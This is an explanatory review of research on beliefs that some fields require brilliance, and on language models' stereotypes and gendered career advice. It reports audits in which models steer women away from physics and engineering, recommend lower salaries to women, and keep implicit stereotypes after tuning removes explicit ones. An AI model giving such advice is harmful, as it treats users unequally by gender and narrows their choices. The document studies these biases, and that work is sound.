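Kind-sounding treatment can also convey doubt. Bauer and colleagues describe research showing that when two pupils achieve the same result, teachers are more likely to give inflated praise, such as "You did incredibly well!", to the one from the poorer family. Classmates who hear this praise conclude that the pupil is hard-working but less clever. Listeners can evidently infer an adviser's expectations of a student from praise alone.

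#### A competitive atmosphere

If people in a field believe success takes brilliance, they have a reason to keep proving they have it. Bauer and colleagues' examples include dominating class discussions, attacking other people's ideas and refusing to admit ignorance. Such behavior makes learning harder for everyone, because students who want to look brilliant avoid asking for help. It may be hardest on students raised to cooperate and consider other people's needs, which Bauer and colleagues argue is more often true of girls, poorer students and many ethnic minorities.

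A student could be confident in her ability and still avoid a field because she dislikes its atmosphere. The surveys of the American public found that people associate fields thought to require brilliance with solitary, competitive work. In real classes that were competitive, students from poorer backgrounds reported more worries about their intellectual ability than richer students did. But teachers choose how competitive their classes are, and students often choose their classes, so something other than competition could have caused the worries.

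The steps in the model with the best experimental support are the effects of saying that a field needs brilliance on women's stated interest and on other people's willingness to recommend women. The claims about impostor feelings, classroom motivation and competitive classes rest largely on correlations. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, and much more of it concerns gender than race.

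### Does the number of women matter more?

The advert experiments don't show whether the mention of a high IQ itself puts women off. A woman who reads that a job needs a high IQ may assume that most of the people doing it are men, and that could be what deters her. Lourenco and colleagues examined this in four studies of 1,680 American adults in total, published in August 2026. They conclude that changing beliefs about brilliance may not be enough, because women care a good deal about how many women already work in a job.

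In Study 1, 96 people estimated the share of women in real occupations, from truck drivers to philosophy professors. Their average estimates were very accurate, correlating at 0.89 with the real shares. People choosing a career evidently have a fair idea of how many women they would work with. Study 1 seems to draw on the same survey as Novick's thesis, which also recruited 103 people and covered 60 occupations, so it adds little independent evidence.

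People expected to belong less in occupations that they thought required brilliance, and this relationship was practically identical for women and men. Women also expected to belong more in occupations where they thought there were more women, but men's answers didn't depend on how many women they thought there were. Across the whole sample, the relationship with brilliance was the stronger of the two (a standardized coefficient of −0.23, against 0.11 for the estimated share of women).

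The remaining studies used the two job adverts. People read one of them, then rated how interested they were in the job and how much they would feel they belonged there. Study 2 gave no information about the other employees. In Study 3, the advert came with a short list of facts about the company, ending with either "75% of our employees are men and 25% are women" or the reverse. Study 4 used the same design with majorities of 60%, 75% and 90%. It was the only preregistered study: the researchers published their design and planned analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

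The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people rated the dedication job than the brilliance job. The figures are approximate conversions from the published test results.

| Study | People | Effect of the message on interest | Effect of the message on belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 194 | Women 0.6, men close to 0 | Unclear overall, but significant among women analysed separately |
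| 3 | 399 | 0.25, with no clear difference between women and men | 0.36 overall; for women, 0.7 in mostly female jobs and 0.24 (not significant) in mostly male jobs |
| 4 | 991 | Women 0.5, men 0.16 (not significant) | 0.33, with no reported difference between women and men |

The message affected interest in all three experiments. In the largest and most careful one, the difference for women was about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the women who read the dedication advert were more interested than the average woman who read the brilliance advert. Women were less interested than men in the brilliance job but about equally interested in the dedication job. These results reproduce the main finding from 2018, and they come from a separate research team that was arguing for the importance of something else.

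The results are less consistent on whether the message affects women *more* than men, which is what matters for the mix of people in a field. The difference between men and women in its effect on interest was statistically significant in Studies 2 and 4 but not in Study 3. Its effect on belonging seems to have been similar for men and women in Study 4. That similarity fits poorly with the Brilliance–Belonging Model, in which belonging explains why some groups react more strongly than others.

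#### The evidence for numbers

The gender ratio had large effects. In Study 3, women were about 0.8 standard deviations more interested in mostly female jobs than in mostly male ones, while men had no clear preference. Women also expected to belong more in a mostly female job that emphasized brilliance than in a mostly male job that emphasized dedication, by about 0.66 standard deviations (p = 0.023). This suggests that the gender ratio affected women's expected belonging more than the wording did.

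In mostly male jobs, Lourenco and colleagues could not detect any effect on women's sense of belonging from the message that the job needs brilliance. The fields at the centre of this debate, such as physics, are also mostly male. If the message makes no difference in those fields, there is less reason to worry about how chatbots describe them.

But this finding is fragile. It depends on about 50 women in each group, who still leaned towards the dedication job by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or more than half a standard deviation. The test for whether the message's effect depended on the ratio and the participant's gender only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Lourenco and colleagues report no such pattern in Study 4, which had about two and a half times as many people.

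The finding also concerns belonging, but in both Study 3 and Study 4, the message's effect on interest did not depend significantly on whether men or women were in the majority. Women preferred the dedication advert even though half of them had just read that most of the employees were men. Interest is probably a better predictor of who applies than belonging is.

The studies also measured belonging poorly, using a scale with two items. One asked whether people would feel that they belonged, and the other, which was scored in reverse, asked whether they would constantly need to prove their worth. These don't measure quite the same thing, since a surgeon might feel at home in a hospital and still feel that she has to prove herself every day. The scale's reliability was between 0.31 and 0.43 in the three advert studies, while the interest scale scored above 0.9. Researchers usually hope for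 at least 0.7. Noisy measures tend to hide real effects, which is another reason not to conclude much from the absence of one. Lourenco and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, and found that several of their results were stronger for the direct question about belonging than for the one about proving oneself.

#### What "over and above" means

Lourenco and colleagues argue that the number of women has an effect separate from that of the message, and that it sometimes overrides the message. Studies 3 and 4 support the separate effect well because they varied the ratio and the message independently, but the claim that numbers override the message is harder to defend.

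In Study 2, for example, the difference between women's and men's reactions to the message was significant (p = 0.043) until the analysis included people's guesses about the share of women (p = 0.074). But the estimated difference hardly changed, falling from 0.57 to 0.49 standard deviations. People also guessed almost the same share of women for the brilliance job (39%) and the dedication job (40%). This suggests that the brilliance advert did not put women off by making them picture more men, which was the most obvious way the gender ratio could have explained the 2018 results.

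Some of the other analyses adjusted for how similar participants felt to the job's typical employees, how well they matched its requirements and how cut-throat they expected the workplace to be. After these adjustments, the message no longer had a significant effect on belonging in Study 4, although the gender difference in its effect on interest remained significant (p = 0.039). Lourenco and colleagues treat these feelings as alternative influences, but in the Brilliance–Belonging Model the message works through them. According to the model, a woman reads that the job needs a high IQ, concludes that she is unlike the people who do it, and loses interest. An analysis that compares only women who feel equally similar to the employees removes that step, so it will make the message's effect look weaker even if the model is right. The same problem arose with mathematics scores in Ginther and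 Kahn's dispute over the original survey.

It also isn't obvious how to decide which influence is bigger. In Study 4, the message changed women's interest by about 0.5 standard deviations. Swapping a male majority for a female one changed it by at least 0.65 standard deviations when the majority was 75% or 90%, but by almost nothing when it was 60%. A less blunt message would presumably have had a weaker effect too, so the ranking depends on how blunt the message is and how much the gender ratio changes. The ratio was also the last fact that people read about the company, stated as a bare percentage, and few real adverts mention it.

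The two influences could reinforce each other. If talk of brilliance deters some women from a field this year, next year's applicants will see fewer women in it and may be less interested for that reason. The imbalance could then outlast the message that helped create it, and changing the message alone might reduce it only slowly. Lourenco and colleagues take a similar view, that both numbers and beliefs need to change.

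### From adverts to real choices

Lourenco and colleagues asked paid volunteers, with an average age between 33 and 40 in the advert studies, to imagine that they had been out of work and were looking for a job, so the studies did not test real career choices. Participants could express interest in a job without applying for it or giving up another one. A real applicant also weighs pay, location, family and the chance of being accepted, any of which could outweigh a few phrases about intelligence.

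An advert also differs from advice because the employer decides whom to hire. A reader who sees that the employer wants people with a high IQ learns something about her chances, and might sensibly look elsewhere without changing her mind about what the occupation requires. A teacher or chatbot that says physics takes brilliance is giving an opinion about a whole field, which the student can ignore. The experiments checked whether participants remembered what the advert emphasized, but not whether they came to believe it, so they provide little evidence about whether a user adopts an adviser's belief.

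The checks may also make the message's effect look stronger than it would be in everyday reading. In Study 4, the researchers excluded 136 of 1,141 people who did not correctly recall what they had read about the job. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how people react to a message they have noticed, but someone skimming a long answer about university courses might not notice a phrase like "natural gift".

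Comparing two adverts also leaves it unclear whether women dislike the brilliance advert or find the dedication advert unusually appealing. An experiment needs a third advert that mentions neither quality to separate these explanations. The difference matters for advice because, if the benefit comes from talking about dedication, an adviser that merely avoids words like "genius" would achieve little.

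Other limitations could lead the experiments to *underestimate* the effect. Participants were adults who read one advert once, whereas a student may hear from people she trusts, from primary school onwards, that mathematics is for clever people. By the time she chooses a degree, she may have dropped the school subjects it requires, which the experiments can't measure. They also can't show whether repeating the message strengthens its effect or whether people get used to it.

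In real settings, by contrast, people make genuine choices, but researchers rarely control the message they hear. Academics in Hannak and colleagues' study did change fields, and women were less likely to enter fields thought to require brilliance, but those fields differ in many other ways. Canning, White and Davis come closer to combining a real setting with a controlled message in *Growth Mindset Messages from Instructors Improve Academic Performance Among First-Generation College Students*. They found that what university instructors tell students can improve the academic performance of those who are the first in their families to attend.

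That result comes from actual students and their work, so messages about ability can matter outside hypothetical adverts. But the messages were about whether students can develop their ability, not whether a subject demands brilliance, and the outcome was performance among people who had already enrolled. A university could test the question more directly by randomly varying the wording of its course descriptions and counting who applies, who enrols and who is still there a year later.

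## What do language models say about talent, effort and who is brilliant?

The experiments on people used messages that researchers wrote. Their results matter for AI career advice only if chatbots produce similar messages when students ask about fields such as physics or nursing.

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no direct evidence on whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini tend to present physics as a field for the gifted. No study turned up that had given a chatbot the questionnaire that psychologists give to people, or that had asked one to describe different fields and counted the references to talent and to effort. Four questionnaire items about each of thirty fields would make 120 questions, which a model could answer in a few minutes.

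Researchers have measured whether language models associate brilliance with men and whether they attribute a person's success to ability or effort. Neither measurement shows whether models describe a field as requiring innate ability. For example, a model could write only about male geniuses and still generate advice for every student that physics takes practice.

### How a model could pick up beliefs about ability

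A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If people often call physicists brilliant but rarely describe nurses that way, the model learns that "brilliant" is more likely to appear in a sentence about a physicist than in one about a nurse. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

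Raters would presumably mark down an answer that called women less clever than men. They would have less reason to mark down "physics rewards a natural gift", which sounds encouraging and mentions no group. Tuning a model on their ratings could therefore remove the explicit stereotype about women but leave the belief that success in physics depends on innate ability.

There is good evidence that ordinary writing contains such beliefs. Students call an instructor "brilliant" or a "genius" more often in fields whose members emphasize talent. *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* reports that fields where reviews use these words more often also have fewer women and African Americans.

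Models also absorb much less obvious associations. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured how masculine or feminine about 100,000 English words and phrases are in 12 language models. People had rated each term from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In every model, more abstract terms had more masculine associations. The most masculine tenth of terms had an average concreteness rating of 2.83, compared with 3.42 for the most feminine tenth. When people and models named whatever came to mind in response to a word, both gave more masculine answers to abstract words, although the task didn't mention gender.

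The association is weak, with an average correlation of −0.17, and abstractness isn't the same as brilliance. But if models learn a pattern that few writers would notice in their own work, they have probably also learned the link between physics and genius.

The evidence on tuning is about stereotypes of groups. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models for stereotypes in two ways. In the open test, a model rated its agreement with statements such as one pairing men with science and women with the arts. In the indirect test, it chose one word to put next to a science term and another to put next to an arts term from a shuffled list of male and female words. The researchers then tuned two small models from Meta's downloadable Llama family on human preferences for harmless answers, and repeated both tests every 100 training steps. Agreement with the stereotyped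 statements fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while scores on the indirect test stayed within a steady range.

Commercial models that had already been tuned showed a similar split. GPT-4o paired men with science and women with the arts in 79% of indirect tests, but agreed with that association only 1% of the time when it was stated openly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66% and 14%.

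The indirect percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. A model that picked two of the ten words at random would make the stereotypical pairing 28% of the time, and one that always picked a male and a female word would make it 50% of the time. By the second standard, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 43% does not indicate a stereotype. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a model that leaned only slightly toward the stereotype could give the stereotypical answer nearly every time.

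Another experiment found that tuning made implied stereotypes worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the untuned and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Tuning reduced open racial bias from about 50% to 8% on the paper's measure, but the tuned model matched "black" with negative words 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the untuned model.

Tuning may be less likely to remove flattering stereotypes than negative ones. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had to choose which group of people fitted a description. When the choice was between races, they refused 13.6% of the time for negative descriptions, such as "criminal", but only 3.4% of the time for positive ones, such as "respected". "Brilliant" is also positive, so models might seldom refuse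 to link it to a group.

Kumar and colleagues also claim that tuned models avoid stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones, but their own scores fit this claim poorly. When asked outright to choose between groups for authority or resources, the models that answered made the stereotypical choice 98% of the time, compared with 82% when completing sentences. The refusal figures are more useful than this broader claim.

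The effect of tuning on a model's descriptions of *fields* matters most for career advice, but it is untested. Tuning might leave talk of natural gifts in place if raters don't notice it, or remove it if they prefer to read that hard work pays off.

### Who is brilliant in a model's stories and pictures

Computer scientists call a brilliance stereotype in a model's output "brilliance bias". Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues began this line of research with *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (2022). They tested the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions. Both models came out before ChatGPT.

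The researchers gave GPT-3 openings to continue, such as "Chloe is super smart", using ten female and ten male names. They gave InstructGPT instructions such as "Write a story about a woman who is a genius". The prompts used four descriptions (brilliant, genius, super smart and brainiac), and the researchers collected 3,200 stories from each model, half about women and half about men. In one InstructGPT story, a female genius is beautiful, has many suitors and meets her true love, while in another, a male genius is an arrogant inventor who can solve any problem.

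The researchers then extracted the adjectives and verbs attached to the characters and scored how strongly each word was associated with women or men. In InstructGPT's stories, "brilliant" scored 0.17 for men and −0.91 for women, although every prompt had asked for an exceptionally clever character. "Invented", "created" and "tinkering" were among the 15 words most typical of men, while "learning" and "striving" were more typical of women. Men also scored higher in both models on standard word lists that rate how much power or control a word implies, while women scored higher for positive sentiment.

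One result comes close to addressing the distinction between talent and effort. In GPT-3's stories, "overcome" scored 0.74 for women and −0.62 for men. The researchers took this as a sign that the model portrays men as naturally able and women as having to work hard. One verb is weak evidence for that, since a character can also overcome illness or prejudice. InstructGPT's stories about women also featured "outsmarted" and "outsmarting", which suggest intelligence.

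The study's main weakness is that every character was supposed to be brilliant. Without stories about ordinary people for comparison, it can't show whether the models played down women's brilliance in particular or would write about any woman's looks and relationships. The study also gives no margins of error for its word scores, so it's hard to tell a real pattern from a few striking words.

Later research suggests that the problem is at least partly general. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories by GPT-3.5 with stories that people had written on Reddit from the same prompts, which did not specifically ask for brilliant characters. In both sets, female protagonists were more strongly associated with appearance and less strongly with intellect than male protagonists were, as one would expect if the model had learned the pattern from human writers.

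*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) also reports that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more likely to assign "standout" descriptions to men in most of the six languages tested. But calling a man outstanding doesn't necessarily mean calling him clever.

Newer models may write about more women but still follow gender stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten prominent models write stories about people in different occupations. The models included more women than labour statistics would predict, which the researchers think is probably a result of tuning. However, the differences in the share of women between occupations matched human stereotypes more closely than they matched the real workforce. For example, a model could make most of its engineers women and still make an even larger share of its nurses women.

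In *Gender Bias and CC*, Shihadeh (2023) later tested four image generators: DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Craiyon. Prompts about geniuses produced men more often than women. "Brilliant" produced more women than men with makeup, jewels and smiles, perhaps because the word also means "shining". But Craiyon's images leaned more heavily towards men for "person" than for "genius person", so its male geniuses may reflect a general tendency to produce images of men. A fair test has to compare geniuses with ordinary people, which the GPT-3 study did not do.

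*Brilliance Bias in Generative AI* (Shihadeh, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, brings this work together. It finds that image generators, particularly Midjourney and DALL-E, mostly depict highly intelligent people as men. It also adds an experiment that gave Midjourney a picture of a woman and the name of an occupation, such as "Professor". Midjourney consistently made the woman's face look more masculine for occupations associated with high intellectual ability. The dissertation's study of text appears to be the 2022 one, so its findings about language models are probably no more recent than that.

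Sim, Brigham and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL in spring 2024 to generate 100 images for each of 12 occupations, including physicist and mathematician, without specifying a gender (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, 2025). More than 75% of the images matched the gender stereotype for the occupation. A student who asks for a picture of a physicist may therefore get a man. But this is evidence about whom the model depicts in the job, and a shortage of women in the pictures needn't imply that physics takes genius.

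### Do models credit success to talent?

*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models explain success and failure. The model reads about someone who succeeded or failed, such as the winner of a national mathematics competition, and chooses from four causes. For a success, these are high effort, high ability, an easy task and good luck. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 400 templates about ten areas of life, including education, sport and technology. They turned these into 140,000 prompts by varying the people's names, gender, nationality, race and religion.

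A model gives each cause a probability, and the researchers combine the four probabilities into one score:

*d* = (effort + ability) − (task difficulty + luck)

*d* is positive when the model favours causes within the person and negative when it favours circumstances. The table shows how two invented models might explain a success.

| | Effort | Ability | Easy task | Luck | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
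| Model A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Model A mostly credits hard work and model B mostly credits talent, but they have the same *d*. This score adds effort and ability together, so it can't show whether a model credits talent more than effort. Subtracting effort from ability would give −0.30 for A and +0.30 for B.

The score would also miss the stereotype that matters most here. If a single model explained women's successes as A does and men's as B does, it would portray women as hard-working and men as gifted, but *d* would be the same for both. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that pooling effort and ability could hide patterns like this.

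According to their appendix, they calculated *d* from log probabilities. If they put the logarithms straight into the formula, *d* would still treat effort and ability alike, but its sign could change. For example, if a model gives effort 0.69, ability 0.01 and the other two causes 0.15 each, *d* is 0.40 with ordinary probabilities but about −1.18 with natural logarithms, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. A model that nearly always credited effort could then appear to favour circumstances.

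The results for each cause are more informative than *d*. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the three main models, consistently used effort more than ability to explain success. Qwen-32B also relied most on effort. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, relied most on task difficulty and luck, and least on ability. None of the three relied most on ability, which is a good reason not to assume that models emphasise talent just because many human writers do.

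Llama's answers were also fairly stable. When the researchers slightly reworded how a prompt stated the person's nationality, Llama gave the same cause 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the nationality and the area of life.

This is only modest evidence about career advice. Explaining why one person won a competition is different from describing what a career in mathematics takes, and someone could credit a winner's training while believing that most people lack the gift to compete. The ten areas of life are too broad to compare physics with psychology. A chatbot answering a student also writes freely, without being given a list of four causes that includes effort.

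The differences between groups don't follow a simple pattern either. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. But when prompts described one person at a time, the models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and mostly external ones for White men. Internal explanations include both effort and ability, so these results don't show whom the models treated as gifted. The prompts also described people other than the user, and an AI adviser might respond differently to a user's own gender or origin.

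### How far the findings apply to current chatbots

None of these studies of brilliance, talent and effort tested the leading public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. GPT-3 and InstructGPT are several generations older. The models in *Talent or Luck?* are more recent but much smaller than the leading commercial models of their time. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kumar and colleagues tested for group stereotypes, are closer to current chatbots, but they are small, cheap versions.

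Zhao and colleagues found that larger untuned Llama models, trained on more text, agreed with open stereotypes less often than smaller ones but showed stronger implied stereotypes. The largest, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), agreed with open stereotypes 3% of the time and made stereotypical pairings 72% of the time. If newer models follow this pattern, a chatbot's answer to whether physics requires innate talent could be misleadingly reassuring, so researchers would also need to read the advice it gives.

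Raj and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones relied less on luck and task difficulty and more on effort and ability. This suggests that newer models might focus more on a student's own qualities, but it doesn't show whether they would emphasize her talent or her work. Companies also tune their models differently, which could easily matter more than size.

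## Do AI advisers send similar people toward different fields?

A chatbot could affect who studies physics without mentioning talent, by recommending the subject to boys more often than to girls with the same marks. Counterfactual audits, which change only a detail such as the user's gender, mostly find that advice differs in stereotypical ways. In an early audit, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA tended to suggest secretarial jobs to women and trade jobs to men, although the pattern was weaker than in American labour statistics.

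People also vary their career advice by gender. In *Stephen versus Stephanie?*, Lekfuangfu and Lordan (2026) asked British students aged 15 and 16 to recommend degrees and careers to a fictitious peer, and found strong evidence that the peer's gender changed the recommendations. A girl who gets gendered advice from a chatbot might therefore have gotten similar advice from her classmates.

### One letter in Italian

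Students writing in Italian can unintentionally reveal their gender through word endings. For example, an undecided young woman writes *sono indecisa*, while a young man writes *sono indeciso*. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used such endings to audit 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their simulated students asked for five degree courses to consider without mentioning any interests or marks.

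In one pair of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. Its other three suggestions were medicine, communication science and biotechnology for the man, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology for the woman.

To compare thousands of such lists, the researchers gave each one a STEM score. A STEM course gets 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth, and other courses get none. A list with STEM courses in first and fourth place scores 5 + 2 = 7, and a list of five STEM courses scores 15.

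A list's score drops by one point when a STEM course swaps places with the non-STEM course just below it. Lists for masculine wording, gender-neutral wording and requests with no information about the student had similar scores, rarely below about 4. The distance between the masculine and feminine score distributions was 1.2 points, so their averages differed by at most that much. The typical shift was therefore small, but about 7% of lists for feminine wording scored 0 or 1, meaning they had almost no STEM courses.

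Smaller models usually showed more bias than larger ones from the same company, but newer models were not reliably less biased. Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models in the audit, was among the least biased on one of the two analyses. The bias also disadvantaged men, because masculine wording led models to suggest a narrower range of subjects.

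A STEM score is poorly suited to studying beliefs about brilliance, because those beliefs also differ among fields outside science. The official Italian classification puts history, philosophy and education in one category, which the models recommended more often to women. But philosophy has a reputation for requiring brilliance and has few women, while education has many. The models could have recommended philosophy less often to women and still recommended the category more often, if they recommended education more.

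### Ranking degrees by how much empathy they need

Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) report the largest gaps, in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*. They suspected that models steer women toward certain subjects because of the stereotype that women are more empathetic. They had models rate how much empathy each of 85 university subjects requires, then chose eight subjects with high ratings, such as nursing, education and psychology, and eight with low ratings, such as physics, mathematics and mining engineering. A simulated high school student then asked a model to rank all 16 without ties.

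A preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (2025), reports 1,200 rankings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat each ranked the subjects 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese for each type of student (female, male and unspecified gender).

The table shows how stating a gender, rather than leaving it out, changed the odds that a subject would be ranked above any given place. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved. The figures are derived from the published regression coefficients.

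| | English, male | English, female | Chinese, male | Chinese, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-empathy subjects | 2.9 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| High-empathy subjects | 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 2.7 |

The odds of subjects like physics ranking high were about four times higher for boys than for girls in English, and nearly five times higher in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the task with 16 jobs, the gaps were about as large or larger.

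In English, the models treated a student of unspecified gender much more like a girl than a boy. But in the Italian audit, requests with no information about the student got answers close to those for men. Chatbots therefore don't seem to consistently assume that their users are male.

The design probably makes the gaps look larger than they would be in a real conversation. The student mentioned only being in high school, feeling unsure and, in most cases, a gender, so the model had little other information to use. A strict ranking can also turn a slight preference into a difference of several places. When the same models rated how suitable mathematics was for each gender on a scale up to 100, the average was 72.5 for women and 75 for men. Because one subject can rise in a ranking only if another falls, the two rows of the table largely show the same result.

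The results fit the empathy explanation, but also several others. Physics, mathematics and astronomy are all on the low-empathy list, but people also associate them with brilliance, mathematical ability and men. Philosophy would help to separate the explanations, because the models rated it as requiring a lot of empathy (72.5 out of 100) and people think it requires brilliance. If empathy alone mattered, the models should have rated philosophy as more suitable for women than for men. They rated it about equally suitable for both, at 70 for women and 71.25 for men, whereas psychology got 87.5 and 73.75. Perhaps the two stereotypes cancelled out. But each of these figures averages only four ratings, and the ranking task's 16 subjects did not include philosophy.

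### Students who already have a background

Real students usually tell an adviser something about what they have studied, which might make their gender matter less. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Should I Study?* with three small, freely downloadable models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They combined three genders (male, female and transgender), three economic classes and 40 nationalities into 360 student profiles. Each simulated student was finishing a first degree and asked for three universities, with programmes, that were likely to accept them for a master's. Each model received every profile ten times, for a total of 10,800 queries per version of the prompt.

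The models steered men toward engineering and computer science, women toward social sciences and development studies, and transgender students disproportionately toward gender studies and social work. When another version of the prompt described students with a strong academic record in engineering, the models still gave women and transgender students many suggestions in social policy.

The researchers also scored how closely the recommended programmes matched each student's interests, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average scores were higher for men than for women with all three models: 0.79 against 0.69 for Llama, 0.51 against 0.45 for Gemma, and 0.79 against 0.72 for Mistral. Transgender students had the lowest scores with Llama and Gemma, but scored about the same as women with Mistral.

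Llama, Gemma and Mistral suggested different fields to men and women, but universities of about the same prestige. On a scale based on international rankings, Llama's and Gemma's suggestions for men and women were within about 0.01 of each other, and Mistral's were slightly more prestigious for women (0.77 against 0.73).

Economic class had a much larger effect on prestige. Mistral's suggestions scored 0.96 for students who described their financial background as high-class and 0.57 for those who described it as low-class. Some of this gap could be sensible, since the prompt asked for realistic options and studying abroad is expensive. But a university's rank doesn't reliably predict what a student would pay there after scholarships, and a poorer student who sees only lower-ranked universities may conclude that she lacks the ability, as well as the money, to attend a higher-ranked one.

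These figures need caution because the models are much smaller than those behind popular chatbots, and the paper gives Llama's overall score for how well its suggestions fit students as 0.39 in one table and 0.58 in another. The gaps of a few hundredths may not mean much. It is more informative that social policy still appeared in the advice to female engineers, because this shows that gender can influence a model's advice even when the student has a relevant background.

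### Advice on pay and priorities

Advice can also differ after someone has chosen a field. The technology news site TNW (2025) reported on a study in which researchers asked several models what salary to request in a negotiation. In one example, ChatGPT suggested $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man with the same profile. The gaps were largest in law and medicine, while advice in the social sciences was nearly identical for men and women.

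The example of $120,000 a year spread widely, and Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* criticized press coverage of the study. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so one striking pair of answers can't show what chatbots typically tell women.

A much larger audit suggests that typical gaps are smaller. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) analysed 86,000 answers about job negotiations. The first of their two studies used 6,000 open-ended requests from marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants, who stated their gender. The models recommended an average of $2,408 more to men.

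The second study was preregistered and used 80,000 requests, split equally between four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. All four models recommended higher salaries to men, and the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the overall average of $5,820 because it depends on how the models are weighted.

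The researchers also asked the models what else candidates should negotiate for. In the open-ended study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. These percentages don't show how often the models raised either topic. If childcare support came up in only ten answers, eight of them to women, the figure would still be 80%. Standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally for women and men.

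In the second study, the models ranked 25 terms by importance. The odds of remote work being ranked higher were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio was similar for parental leave. For company shares, women's odds were 0.61 times men's. Differences were statistically significant for every term except wellness programmes, but with 80,000 answers even trivial differences become significant, so their sizes matter more. In the open-ended study, 68% of mentions of mental health support and wellness programmes were in advice to women, but the stricter ranking test found no significant difference for wellness programmes.

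To test whether the pattern matched a stereotype, the researchers had 500 American adults rate how strongly people associate each term with a traditional breadwinner or a caregiver. The ratings corresponded closely to the models' priorities, with terms associated with caregivers ranking lower for men (a correlation of −0.71). The candidates had not mentioned children or family.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own wishes is discrimination, even if the average is right. This is their reply to the defence that the models' advice would suit many women because women on average value flexible work more. They add that women's stated preferences partly reflect the jobs and childcare available to them. The same disagreement arises over degrees. If more girls than boys enjoy psychology, recommending it to girls whose interests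 are unknown will please more people than recommending it to boys whose interests are unknown, but it will also help preserve the subject's current gender balance.

The audit covers only American jobs, English prompts and names typical of White people. It also concerns professionals already in a career, so it can't show whether the same models would send a seventeen-year-old toward a different field. It does show that fairly recent commercial models still change their advice in response to a name.

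### Recommending AI to everyone

Chatbots can also steer people without treating any group differently. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study and in 61% of the career lists. Across all four topics, AI was usually the first suggestion when it appeared.

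That could be good advice, given how quickly AI is changing the economy. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often a model *should* recommend AI, so they call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for comparisons with real data.

For one such comparison, the researchers used 2,004 records of American jobs and matched AI jobs with other jobs of the same occupation code, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award, relative to similar computing programmes.

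A counterfactual audit could miss the effect of how a chatbot describes a field, because boys and girls might react differently to the same description. The experiments on job adverts suggest that describing AI as a field for exceptional minds would put off more women than men. Trabelsi and colleagues did not examine how the models described the field, so the models may not describe it this way. But their results show that models from different companies can share a strong preference for one field, and a shared way of describing it could reach just as many students.

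### How a gap could arise without knowing the user's gender

In every gender audit described so far, the model gets some clue to the person's gender, even if it is only a word ending. An experiment on human advisers suggests that a chatbot might advise women and men differently even without such a clue.

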